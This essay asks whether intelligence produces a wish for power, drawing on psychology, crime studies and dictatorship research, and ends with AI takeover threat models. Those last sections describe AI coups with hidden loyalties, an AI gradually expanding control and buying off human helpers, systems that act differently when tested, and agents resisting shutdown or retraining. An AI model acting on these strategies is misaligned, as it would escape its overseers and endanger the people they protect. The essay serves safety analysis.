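If the true correlation between intelligence and the wish for power is zero, that would support LeCun's claim, which Bostrom shares, that intelligence does not produce a wish to dominate. But it would also mean that intelligent people want power about as much as everyone else does. If most of the smartest people do not want to rule, as LeCun says, that would be because most people in general do not want to.

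Even if the correlation between ability and ambition were zero, many people would be both very able and very ambitious. In a country of 50 million adults, 500,000 are in the top 1% for ability. If ambition is unrelated to ability, 5,000 of them are also in the top 1% for ambition.

Two opposite effects could also cancel out. Greater ability might strengthen the wish for power because able people see more uses for it, and weaken it by the same amount because they find other pursuits more interesting. A survey would then find no link between ability and the wish for power. In an AI system that could identify uses for power but had no competing interests, only the first effect would remain.

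Another weakness of the questionnaires as evidence about AI is that they mostly measure how callous, manipulative or self-important people are. Somebody who wants to run the health ministry to eradicate malaria may score low on all three and still pursue the post relentlessly. The near-zero correlations are fairly good evidence that intelligence does not make people want power for its own sake, but much weaker evidence about whether it leads them to pursue power as a means to other goals.

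### Approval Reward

If cleverer people are neither much more nor much less callous than others, as the results on psychopathy suggest, then intelligence is probably not what makes most people considerate. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed in *Social drives 2* that the cause is an evolved drive, which he calls "Approval Reward".

Byrnes thinks of the brain as a system that learns from rewards, some of which are innate, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. He suggests that another innate reward is the pleasure we feel when people we like or admire feel good about us, with a matching displeasure when they disapprove. Imagining their reaction also produces some of this reward, so a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he puts on a pair, even if he is alone. Byrnes guesses that many people turn their attention thousands of times a day to how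 others see them.

This would explain why people seldom plan ruthlessly, that is, by choosing whatever gets results no matter who objects. On Byrnes's account, someone who saves up for a car finds saving immediately rewarding, apart from the later benefit, because she is proud of it and may be telling her friends about it. A plan whose first step would disgust everyone she admires gives her no such immediate reward, so she rarely takes that step even if the plan would work.

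The effect should partly persist even when a person is sure that nobody will find out. *Social drives 2* compares such a person to someone who sits on a sealed box containing a giant spider and feels anxious despite knowing it cannot get out. Byrnes expects the inhibition to be weak in these cases and thinks it may fade as people learn that they can get away with things. He also thinks that sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward.

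Approval Reward can also make people ambitious. Byrnes uses it to explain why people pursue prestige as well as why they obey norms, and he notes that people will follow whatever norms their friends and idols hold, including ruthless ones. He attributes dominance to a different drive, which *Social status part 2/2* loosely describes as "a drive to feel feared". If he is right, a machine without Approval Reward would lack both a common motive for seeking rank and a common reason for restraint.

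In December 2025 Byrnes used the hypothesis to explain why people disagree about AI. He thinks that those who expect well-behaved machines are assuming, often without noticing, that the machines will have something like Approval Reward. Whether they will depends on how developers build them:

- **Language models** learn by imitating human writing, so they also pick up behaviour typical of Approval Reward. People disagree about whether this behaviour would last as the models became more powerful, and Byrnes takes no side because he doubts that such models can reach general intelligence.
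- **Reinforcement-learning agents** learn from a reward that programmers define. They would have no Approval Reward unless the programmers built it in, and nobody yet knows how. Secretly rewarding a robot whenever it is seen to follow the rules would, Byrnes argues, teach it to want to be seen following them.
- **Utility maximisers** are idealised agents like the one in Tarsney's model. Byrnes does not think that Approval Reward can be fitted into this framework at all and still have the effects it has in people.

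Current systems fall between the first two cases, because developers first train them on human text and then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks. The hypothesis does not predict how much of the imitated restraint remains after reinforcement learning.

Approval Reward is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes calls parts of it speculative. As far as he knows, no one has found the groups of neurons that he thinks distinguish friends from enemies. One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that Approval Reward cannot explain how people first came to punish those who break norms, because punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. In a reply the reader found plausible, Byrnes said that anger at people who get in our way comes first, for reasons unrelated to approval. In his account, people then learn that anger at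 an act signals dislike of it, and they begin to punish in order to send that signal.

Other readers complained that the idea is too elastic. If it explains saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and it is unclear what would count as evidence against it. Someone else suggested that people do seek power ruthlessly, and seem considerate only because consideration is usually the most effective way to get it. This implies that a more powerful agent could stop being considerate. Another suggestion was that doing what one's community would approve of is a sensible rule of thumb in a world too complicated to predict. The implication for AI is then the opposite, since a machine might learn the same habit without having the drive.

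### How to tell a drive from a means

Much of this disagreement is about whether people want power, or refrain from seeking it, for its own sake or for some other reason. The two motives can produce the same behaviour for years, but should produce different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, a councillor might run for mayor and say she only wants a bridge built. If her rival credibly promises to build it, she no longer has her stated reason for running.

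| What changes | If she wants power only as a means | If she wants power for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge will be built anyway | She stops | She keeps running |
| A party offers her a grand post with no say over bridges | She declines | She is tempted |
| She finds that a petition would work as well | She switches to the petition | She keeps running |

We can also reverse the test by looking at people who have never shown any interest in power. If a scientist has avoided committees all her life but fights for a seat on one as soon as it threatens her laboratory, she probably wants the seat as a means of protecting her laboratory.

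Real cases are harder to interpret. The councillor might stay in the race because she doesn't trust her rival's promise, even if she wants power only as a means to something else. She may also have both motives, or may have come to enjoy campaigning. Some goals can never be fully achieved. A ruler who seeks power in order to be safe can always be a little safer, so he may never stop seeking it, and an observer could not tell him apart from a ruler who loves power for its own sake.

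The test is easier to run on an AI system, because researchers can give copies of it different goals and see whether its interest in power changes. But a system that seeks power only as a means to its goals may still be dangerous. Russell's coffee-fetching robot values its survival only because it must survive to fetch the coffee, and it would still disable a human who tried to switch it off.

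## Studies of behaviour when punishment and reputation are removed

A councillor who has never taken a bribe may find bribery repugnant, or she may only fear prison and disgrace. We can learn little from her record about which it is, as the earlier arithmetic on restraint showed, and law and reputation act on nearly everyone in the same way. Comparing countries doesn't resolve this either. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) notes that where societies tolerate corruption, they may also punish it less, so officials in Norway might be honest because of conscience or because they fear prosecution. To separate these motives, researchers need cases in which people from different backgrounds can break the same rule and nothing happens to those who get caught.

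### Diplomats' parking in New York

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in Manhattan ignore parking tickets without penalty. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel used the city's records to compare 149 countries. Most diplomats faced much the same shortage of parking spaces, since 87% of the missions were within a mile of the UN complex.

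If only the fear of punishment kept people law-abiding, diplomats from every country should have parked wherever they liked. Their behaviour varied enormously:

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, 1997–2002 | The same, 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

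Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rate as corrupt tended to leave more parking tickets unpaid. The difference in corruption between Nigeria and Norway corresponds to a difference of about 80% in unpaid tickets. National income does not explain this, so the reason isn't just that rich countries rent garages for their staff. The pattern also holds for tickets issued late at night and away from the UN, when few diplomats were likely to be on official business.

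However, the simple correlation between corruption and unpaid tickets per diplomat was only about 0.18. Kuwait had the worst record although experts rated it less corrupt than average, while Colombia and Ecuador had poor ratings and no unpaid tickets. Individual diplomats can also strongly affect a country's total. A World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the study reports that 66 diplomats from four Nordic countries had 12 unpaid tickets between them, almost all of them from one Finn.

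In October 2002, the US State Department allowed New York City to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid parking tickets. Violations fell by about 98%. Fisman and Miguel conclude that enforcement had a larger effect than differences in norms between countries, although losing diplomatic plates is a mild punishment.

The second column of figures shows that good behaviour under enforcement reveals little about how people would behave without it. After 2002, Kuwaiti diplomats each left about one ticket unpaid every seven years on average, and Norwegians left none. Someone who saw only those years would think the two groups almost equally scrupulous. The same problem arises with Carlsmith's employees, who all stay honest while theft is risky.

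Some of the restraint also wore off, as diplomats left more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional rise was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level, and almost all of it happened before 2002. Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats gradually learned they would not be punished, which is also what Byrnes would expect if restraint comes from internalised approval. This is weaker evidence than the 98% fall, because the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier behaviour.

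Immunity removed legal punishment, but diplomats' own governments could still have disciplined them. Fisman and Miguel think this was rare. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, most of them about the general problem. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their postings did not leave sooner than others. A former city commissioner for the UN recalled that missions rarely, if ever, punished anyone over parking. Fisman and Miguel admit that this evidence is inconclusive, because diplomats may have parked legally to stay out of trouble at home. Norwegian diplomats might also have cared what their colleagues thought. Their clean record therefore shows how much restraint remained without fines, but conscience may account for only part of it.

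### Cities without police

Police strikes provide evidence about crimes closer to those that people fear most. On 7 October 1969, Montreal's 3,800 police officers stopped work in a dispute over pay. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)*, there were seven bank robberies, more than 30 armed hold-ups and over 450 break-ins that day. In the evening a crowd burned a transport company's buses and limousines and looted shops downtown. Time reported that a doctor shot a burglar dead in his suburban home.

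Montreal was not peaceful before the riot, so we cannot conclude that only the police had kept it peaceful. Separatists had been planting bombs there for years, and armed bank robberies were common. The riot began as a protest by taxi drivers against the transport company's monopoly at the airport, and activists and a motorcycle gang joined in. Provincial police and soldiers were also on duty, so the city still had some policing.

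Copenhagen lost its police for much longer. In September 1944, the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish force, and an unarmed watch corps took over that could do little unless it caught a criminal in the act. *General Prevention* (Andenaes, 1952), drawing on a book by a Danish state prosecutor, reports that the city had ten robberies in 1939, about ten a month by 1943, and soon more than 100 a month after the arrests. Payments on theft insurance rose at least tenfold, so changes in record-keeping cannot explain the whole increase. Much heavier sentences for the few robbers who reached court did not stop the rise.

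Embezzlement and fraud, however, do not seem to have increased much. An embezzler's victim usually knows who did it, while a robber can escape unidentified, so a cashier who emptied the till would still have lost his job and reputation even without police. The occupation and wartime shortages make it hard to tell how many of the robberies were due to the absence of police, but they should have tempted cashiers too.

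Andenaes also describes how Norway called in its banknotes in 1945 and made people register their bank accounts and securities. This revealed huge sums that people had hidden from the tax authorities, and in some districts people had declared only a small percentage of their bank holdings. He concluded that almost everyone who could evade tax without risk had done so. This seems too strong, because Norway had just spent five years under occupation and some savers may have thought it patriotic to hide money from the authorities. But the episode suggests that respectable people with savings are also more likely to break the law when they expect no punishment.

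The best-measured case is a police strike in Ceará, a violent Brazilian state of nearly nine million people, in February 2020. The officers wanted higher pay, so the timing probably did not depend on the crime rate. In *What happens when the police go on strike?*, Aziani (2022) tentatively estimates that the police presence fell by half, even after the government sent in soldiers. There were 72 homicides in the week before the strike, 201 in its first week, 137 in its second, and 72 in the week after.

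Aziani compared Ceará with Alagoas, another violent state in the region, whose police did not strike. In those two weeks, homicides rose to about 1.6 times their earlier average in Alagoas and about 3.5 times in Ceará. If Ceará would otherwise have followed Alagoas, the strike roughly doubled the number of killings. Ceará also had drug gangs fighting over cocaine routes. Mancha warns that in places with such conflicts, researchers have to separate the effect of losing the police from the effect of gangs using the opportunity to attack each other. Killings between gangs are weak evidence of how people outside them would behave without police.

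Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Cardoso and Resende (2018) estimate that police strikes in Brazil from 2010 to 2014 raised homicide rates by 16% on average across 3,597 municipalities. Pfuhl (1983), in *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime*, found that strikes in 11 American cities had no significant or systematic effect on burglary, robbery, larceny or car theft. Supervisors, reserves and state police stood in for many of the strikers in those cities. Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst (2022), in *Do Police Make Too Many Arrests?*, found no increase in crime when American police forces temporarily made fewer arrests after an officer died on duty. People may not notice a modest cut in enforcement, or may not change their behaviour unless they expect to get away with a crime.

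Even in Ceará's worst week, nearly everyone refrained from murder. We can't attribute all of this restraint to conscience, because a killer still risked revenge from the victim's friends and arrest once the police strike ended. But the strikes suggest that enforcement matters most for a small minority, who can do a great deal of damage when it stops.

### Anonymous sharing games

Laboratory experiments can remove reputation as well as punishment. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets her decide how much to share with a stranger. The stranger has no say in the decision and never learns who made it. Many people still share some of the money.

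In the ordinary dictator game, where one person decides how much money to share with a stranger, the experimenter can see what each person gives, and people may be generous in order to look good. In 1994, the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues published a double-blind version. Each person took an envelope to a private place, removed as much money as they liked and put in blank slips of paper to keep the envelope equally thick. Some envelopes had contained only paper from the start, so an envelope without money did not prove that anyone had taken it all. Most people kept everything, but a sizeable minority still left money for a stranger, even though nobody could thank or blame them.

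In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested whether people who share with a stranger really care about that stranger. Participants chose between two options, one of which paid them slightly more. When they could see that this option would leave the other person much worse off, most chose the fairer one. In another version, they had to press a button to see what the other person would get, which was free. Many did not press it and took the higher payment. When the two people's interests conflicted in this version, only a minority chose the fair option.

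Some of the generosity in the first version therefore came from a wish not to be knowingly unfair. People can satisfy this wish by learning the facts and acting fairly, or by avoiding the facts. People with political power have many opportunities to avoid them. For example, a minister can choose not to read the report on what his policy did to a distant province.

The double-blind experiments may still overstate generosity, because people who are handed free money in a laboratory and told how to give it away can guess that the researchers are interested in giving. When the economist John List also let people take money from the stranger, far fewer gave anything. Being able to take money is closer to the temptations of office than only being able to give it, and it seems to change what people regard as decent behaviour.

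### Whether clever people avoid getting caught

LeCun's argument is about the smartest people, who look unusually law-abiding in official records. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) cites research that puts the average IQ of offenders about 8 points below the population average. But official records include only people who got caught. Suppose that 10 in 100 people steal, whatever their intelligence, and that the police catch half of the thieves of average ability but only a fifth of the very clever ones. The records will show 5 thieves per 100 people of average ability and 2 per 100 very clever people, which wrongly suggests that intelligence makes people more honest.

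The differential-detection hypothesis in criminology is that clever offenders are better at escaping detection. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested it on 13-year-olds in New Zealand by comparing delinquents known to the police with delinquents who had no police record. If the hypothesis were correct, the second group should have had higher IQs. The two groups' IQs did not differ significantly, and both groups scored lower than children with no history of delinquency. This is good evidence against the hypothesis for young teenagers. Foresight is more useful to an adult committing fraud than to a child stealing sweets, so the result may not apply to the crimes of powerful people.

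In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson surveyed adults about 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. He compared 465 people with IQs of 130 or more (average 148.7) with 756 controls (average 115.4). To his surprise, the high-IQ group was more likely to report having offended and also reported more offences. The share of people who admitted to any white-collar crime rose by about three percentage points from each IQ band to the next. White-collar crime here includes copying copyrighted material as well as misreporting on tax forms and manipulating accounts, so many of these offenders had done nothing very serious.

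Marvelli (2017), reviewing Oleson's book *Criminal Genius*, notes that the high-IQ offenders reported lower rates of arrest, prosecution and sentencing. This fits the differential-detection hypothesis, but it could also mean that they committed different crimes or could afford better lawyers.

Oleson's recruitment makes the comparison between his groups hard to trust. The high-IQ group came from elite universities, prisons in the United States and Britain, and a society for people with very high IQs. The controls were students, with no prison sample, so the high-IQ group would probably have reported more crime even if intelligence had no effect. Several other high-IQ societies refused to take part. People who join such a society may differ from equally clever people who don't, and those willing to answer questions about their crimes may differ from those who aren't. Oleson also surveyed the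 two groups seven years apart and had to estimate some IQs from education or occupation. The controls had well above average IQs, so the survey cannot show whether very clever people offend more than ordinary people do.

The interviews are more useful as examples. Oleson's *High-IQ Crime* quotes a management consultant who lost his job and robbed his first bank at 43, after "a feasibility study" to estimate the return. He planned to stop after his third bank, but detectives caught him there. He had never broken the law before his circumstances changed, so an employer checking his record would have found nothing. Other interviewees described feeling isolated at school or among other adults. Oleson suggests that weak ties to other people may explain some high-IQ crime, and someone who feels no attachment to a community does have less reason to fear its disapproval.

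The survey therefore gives us a reason to distrust the official records of clever people, but not a better estimate of their honesty. They may be slightly more or slightly less honest than average, but we have no good evidence that they are so much more honest that we could relax enforcement for them.

### Larger prizes and artificial agents

Sanctions explain much of the human restraint in these studies, especially where the offender can stay anonymous. But some restraint remains without sanctions, and the best evidence for this is the parking study and the double-blind games.

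But little money was at stake in these studies. Almost every parking ticket carried a $55 fine, and the sharing games involved small sums. Larger prizes are more tempting, and might overcome scruples that are strong enough to stop a diplomat from parking illegally. Seizing power also does much more harm than parking illegally, and many people who would leave a ticket unpaid would be horrified by a coup. These studies don't show whether temptation or horror grows faster as the stakes rise.

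Sanctions differ in how well they would work on AI systems. A fine deters people because they have other uses for the money. It would not affect an AI system that had no money and no use for it, but developers could achieve much the same effect by restricting computing power or tools that a system needed for its goals.

Prison takes away years of a limited life, along with the company of family and friends. Developers can confine a system or shut it down, which would matter to a system whose goals required it to keep running. If other copies could finish the work, however, shutting down one copy would do little to hinder those goals. Developers can also retrain a system to pursue different goals, which courts cannot do to an offender. An agent that aimed to keep its present goals might try harder to avoid retraining than confinement.

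Loss of reputation has a partial counterpart in AI models. If one copy of a model misbehaves, people can stop trusting every copy, so a model with long-term plans would have a strong reason to protect its reputation. But a person who loses her reputation feels shame as well as suffering practical losses, and the double-blind games suggest that some people behave well even when no practical loss is possible. Whether a trained system has anything that functions like shame depends on what it learned in training.

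All of these sanctions depend on detection. Developers can record everything a system writes, so it is in the same position as the Copenhagen cashier, provided that somebody reads and understands the records. They can also test the system thousands of times in situations where it seems able to misbehave unobserved, which nobody could do with diplomats. But an AI system may suspect a trap, whereas a diplomat in New York knew that his immunity was real. Some systems behave differently when they recognise a test.

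## Historical records of rulers and the people they depend on

Courts and police can do little to a ruler who controls them. But he still needs people to guard him, collect his taxes and carry out his orders, and any of them might refuse. This dependence is probably the oldest check on ambition, and it limits clever rulers as well as stupid ones. If it explains much of why so few people gain great power, human history is a poor guide to an AI system that could do without human help.

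### Why nobody rules alone

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in strength because the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others. Even the strongest man in a village has to sleep, and three neighbours can overpower him when he is awake. Hobbes thought this equal ability gave people equal hope of getting what they wanted, which led them to fight. On his account, rough equality limits how much power a person can hold by strength alone without reducing how much he wants.

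About a century earlier, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie had asked how one man could dominate a whole country. He answered that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own and relies on the eyes and hands of the people he oppresses, so he would fall if they stopped serving him. He argued that they seldom stop because a handful of favourites profit from the tyrant's rule, hundreds of people profit from serving the favourites, and thousands more hold posts under them.

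David Hume made a similar point in a 1741 essay on government, arguing that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion." He applied this to despots too. A sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion, because he had no second set of guards to force them.

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), turns this idea into a model. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in who rules. The winning coalition is the smallest group within it whose support is enough to keep the ruler in office. A ruler can buy support with private rewards, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads. With a billion dollars, a ruler who needs 100 supporters can give each of them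 $10 million. A ruler who needs ten million supporters can give each of them only $100, and may win more support by building roads.

The theory also explains why small coalitions stay loyal. A supporter who helps a rival to power may not get a place in the rival's coalition. Suppose the rival will fill a coalition of 100 at random, and each place is worth $10 million. If only 200 people are eligible, a defector has an even chance of a place, so the ruler must pay each supporter more than $5 million to keep him. If 100,000 are eligible, the defector's chance is one in a thousand, and anything over $10,000 is enough. A dictator therefore gains from making many people eligible and relying on few of them.

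Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues could not measure the size of coalitions directly, so they inferred it from features of a country's government, such as whether the military ran it and how openly it recruited its leaders. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that much of the statistical support disappears after properly accounting for how democratic each country is. The logic of buying loyalty does not depend on those statistics, but it assumes that supporters want rewards only a ruler can give.

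### How dictators lose office

If rulers depend on their helpers, the helpers should be their greatest danger. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), tested this with data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He left out leaders who died naturally or lost office through an election, a ruling body's vote or a hereditary succession, because they may have consented to the change. He could establish what happened to 303 of the 316:

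| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders forced them out | 205 | 68% |
| The public overthrew them | 32 | 11% |
| They stepped down under public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Someone assassinated them | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are members of the ruler's inner circle, his government, or his army and police. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldier took part. He counts Brezhnev's replacement of Khrushchev in 1964 as a coup, although the party's Central Committee formally approved it. Even if insiders had removed none of the 13 leaders whose cases were unclear, their share would still be 65%. The pattern also holds among leaders who had lasted at least a year.

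The 68% is a share of the dictators who were forced out. About a third of all dictators in Svolik's wider data left office in other ways, so insiders removed a little under half of the total. The figures also omit plots that rulers prevented by sharing power or purging the plotters first.

Some of the popular uprisings also depended on insiders. In December 1989, crowds in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu, who ordered his security forces to disperse them. When the protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest. The army could probably have prolonged his rule by continuing to use force.

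Few of these insiders were defending anyone's liberty. Brezhnev wanted Khrushchev's job, and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who deposed Tunisia's president in 1987, ruled as a dictator until 2011. A ruler's helpers limit how much power he can keep, but often because they want it themselves. People who depend on others can therefore still be very ambitious.

Svolik also explains how a ruler can escape this check. His allies can threaten to remove him if he takes more than his share, but a rebellion might fail, so they may let a small grab pass. Each success then makes him harder to remove. Some invented numbers show how far this can go. An ally's share of power is worth 10 to him. A rebellion would bring him 12 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and each grab by the ruler takes 1 from his share and cuts the rebellion's chance of success by ten percentage points:

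| Grabs so far | Ally's share | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Value of rebelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 30% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 2.4 |

The ally never has a reason to rebel. But if the ruler had announced all four grabs at the start, the ally would have rebelled at once, because 7.2 is more than 6. An ally who looks ahead should see the danger, but he may not know the ruler's plans, and he would rather somebody else took the risk of rebelling.

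Svolik calls rulers who complete this process "established autocrats" and expects them to be rare. Stalin began as the first among equals and ended with unlimited power over every Soviet official. Regular meetings and formal rules can make the process harder because they let all the ruler's allies see each attempt to take more power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) review recent research and find that modern dictators use many institutions to share spoils and make concessions, including parties, legislatures and cabinet posts for several ethnic groups.

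### How foragers restrain would-be dominators

Small foraging bands have no police force for a ruler to control, so they show what happens when everyone can resist him. For *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm searched descriptions of hundreds of small societies for cases in which ordinary members restrained someone who tried to dominate them. He concluded that these societies have an inverted hierarchy, in which the followers together dominate anyone who might lead them.

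The mildest method is ridicule. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a man who has killed a large animal is supposed to say that he saw almost nothing, and the people who help him carry it home complain about coming so far for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that people refuse to let a hunter boast because "someday his pride will make him kill somebody." Boehm adds that credit for the kill and the job of sharing the meat go to the owner of the first arrow that hits. Hunters often trade arrows, so the best hunter often shoots with an arrow that belongs to someone else.

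If ridicule fails, a band can ostracise an overbearing member or move camp without him. An Utku family in northern Canada adopted the anthropologist Jean Briggs, but the Utku later shunned her for three months because they found her too assertive. Some groups kill such members. The Netsilik executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them, and the Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders. Boehm notes that a whole community can easily kill a man who has no bodyguards or loyal police.

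Boehm's evidence is uneven. He used any source with relevant information rather than a systematic sample, and he also looked for small societies that a strong leader dominated. He left out some killings of supposed sorcerers in New Guinea because the anthropologist who reported them did not think the killers were deliberately choosing aggressive people. In several hundred accounts of foragers, he found only a few detailed descriptions of a political crisis. Most anthropologists stayed for a year or two, spoke the language imperfectly and were studying something else.

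For a later survey, Boehm tried to choose societies similar to prehistoric ones. He told Smithsonian Magazine, in *How Humans Became Moral Beings*, that he had excluded mounted hunters, fur traders and the very hierarchical peoples of America's northwest coast. This may be reasonable if such societies could not have existed in the Ice Age, but removing hierarchical foragers makes the sample more uniformly egalitarian. His claim that nomadic bands resist domination is therefore safer than any claim about foragers in general.

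Boehm thinks that humans, like the African great apes, are born with a tendency to form hierarchies, and that foragers suppress it by acting together. Briggs's adoptive father, Inuttiaq, was more forceful than other Utku and liked to show off, and she thought he might have been a leader in a different society. His neighbours gave him little chance to lead. Someone who judged human ambition by the Utku's lack of chiefs would underestimate it.

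Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2018), in *Zoon Politikon*, argue that bands succeeded where groups of chimpanzees mostly fail because hunting weapons undermined rule by physical strength. A weak man with a spear could kill a strong one, so leaders had to persuade people. This is close to Hobbes's argument, and it suggests that the balance of power can change when weapons do. It changed again after people took up farming, when chiefs and kings appeared. Stored grain may have helped, since rulers could use it to pay guards.

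### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

History also has cases in which a small force defeated much larger powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, used three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020):

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, fled the capital when its people rebelled, and returned in 1521 to conquer it.
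- **Francisco Pizarro** entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor at a meeting to which he had promised to come in peace, and then ruled through him and later puppets.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

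Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only modest advantages, so an AI might not need godlike technology to take over the world. The Spaniards who conquered Mexico had guns that took a long time to reload, and many of the soldiers exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have succeeded. He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been attacking African ports for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

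Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease, which historians such as Alfred Crosby regard as central to the European conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had entered their capital and seized their emperor, that it also killed Cortés's native allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. He accepted that it may have helped the Spaniards by causing chaos they could exploit. His reply is more convincing for Mexico than for Peru, where an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war. Disease may weaken an empire by killing its commanders, even when many of its people survive.

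The objection about allies matters more here. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The historian Matthew Restall and others stress that the Spaniards faced many separate peoples rather than a single population. Many of these peoples were enemies of one another, and some sought allies against the Aztecs, the strongest local power. After the war the Spaniards governed largely through native elites and existing tribute systems, and took generations to gain more direct control.

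In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. He also mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved. He chose his three cases because they succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such attempts work.

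These cases confirm that conquerors depend on others, but they also show that this dependence can do little to protect those people. Cortés's allies could have stranded him in 1521 by going home. They chose to stay because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs, which may even have been sensible at the time, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with a war between human factions in which one side relies on AI advisers, who end up as its real rulers.

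### If machines can do the work

Cortés, Stalin and the sultan's guards all lived when only people could supply labour, administration and armed force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens if machines can supply them too. It is mainly about a small group of people using AI to seize power. Davidson discussed the paper with Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview that begins with how coups work without AI.

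The outcome of an ordinary coup depends heavily on what soldiers expect. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already succeeded. The coup fails if enough soldiers doubt the announcement, or if somebody reports the plot in time.

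Davidson and his colleagues worry that AI could remove this obstacle. The head of a state or company could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a hidden loyalty that would persist after other institutions adopted it. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or weapons design. The paper recommends that developers train systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most powerful capabilities among several institutions. If these measures worked, an AI system might refuse an order, as Ceauşescu's army did.

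A ruler with AI guards would still have Hume's problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to keep it under control. Such a coup could therefore make it easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, to take power for itself. The commenter adds that if the AI handed power to the plotter as instructed, that would be evidence of its loyalty. The plotter would have to take the risk before seeing that evidence.

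The opposing view is that people will still control most of what anyone needs to exercise power. Patel, for example, claims that power comes from authority and trust. Officers act on a president's signature because they recognise it, and a bank moves a billionaire's money because it honours his password. A clever outsider could steal the password, but the bank can reverse a transfer, and officers can ignore an order they believe is false. Machines also need power stations, chip factories and data centres, and the people who build and repair these could stop.

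Rulers' dependence on other people is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden takeover by a system that controls only software. The objection weakens as people hand over the jobs the system relies on, because legitimacy restrains a ruler only while someone who cares about it can refuse to obey. An order that human officers would question may go unchallenged if software checks the signature and drones carry it out.

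### Human helpers and copies of one system

An AI that needs people to maintain its hardware or carry out its plans is in something like a human ruler's position. Its helpers can refuse, and they may be a greater danger to it than its declared enemies. Selectorate theory suggests it would need to satisfy only the people whose help was essential, perhaps a few officials and engineers, with money, good advice or promises. Svolik's account suggests it would do better to expand its control in small steps, each too minor to be worth resisting. Like Cortés's allies, its helpers might have good reasons of their own to cooperate.

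In one respect, an AI's human helpers would be a weaker check than a dictator's. A general knows which ruler he serves, but an engineer who repairs a data centre or a contractor who takes instructions by email may not know that an AI is pursuing a plan. The !Kung can ridicule a boastful hunter because they all know who made the kill. People can withdraw their cooperation from an AI only if they can see what it is doing and agree on when to stop helping it.

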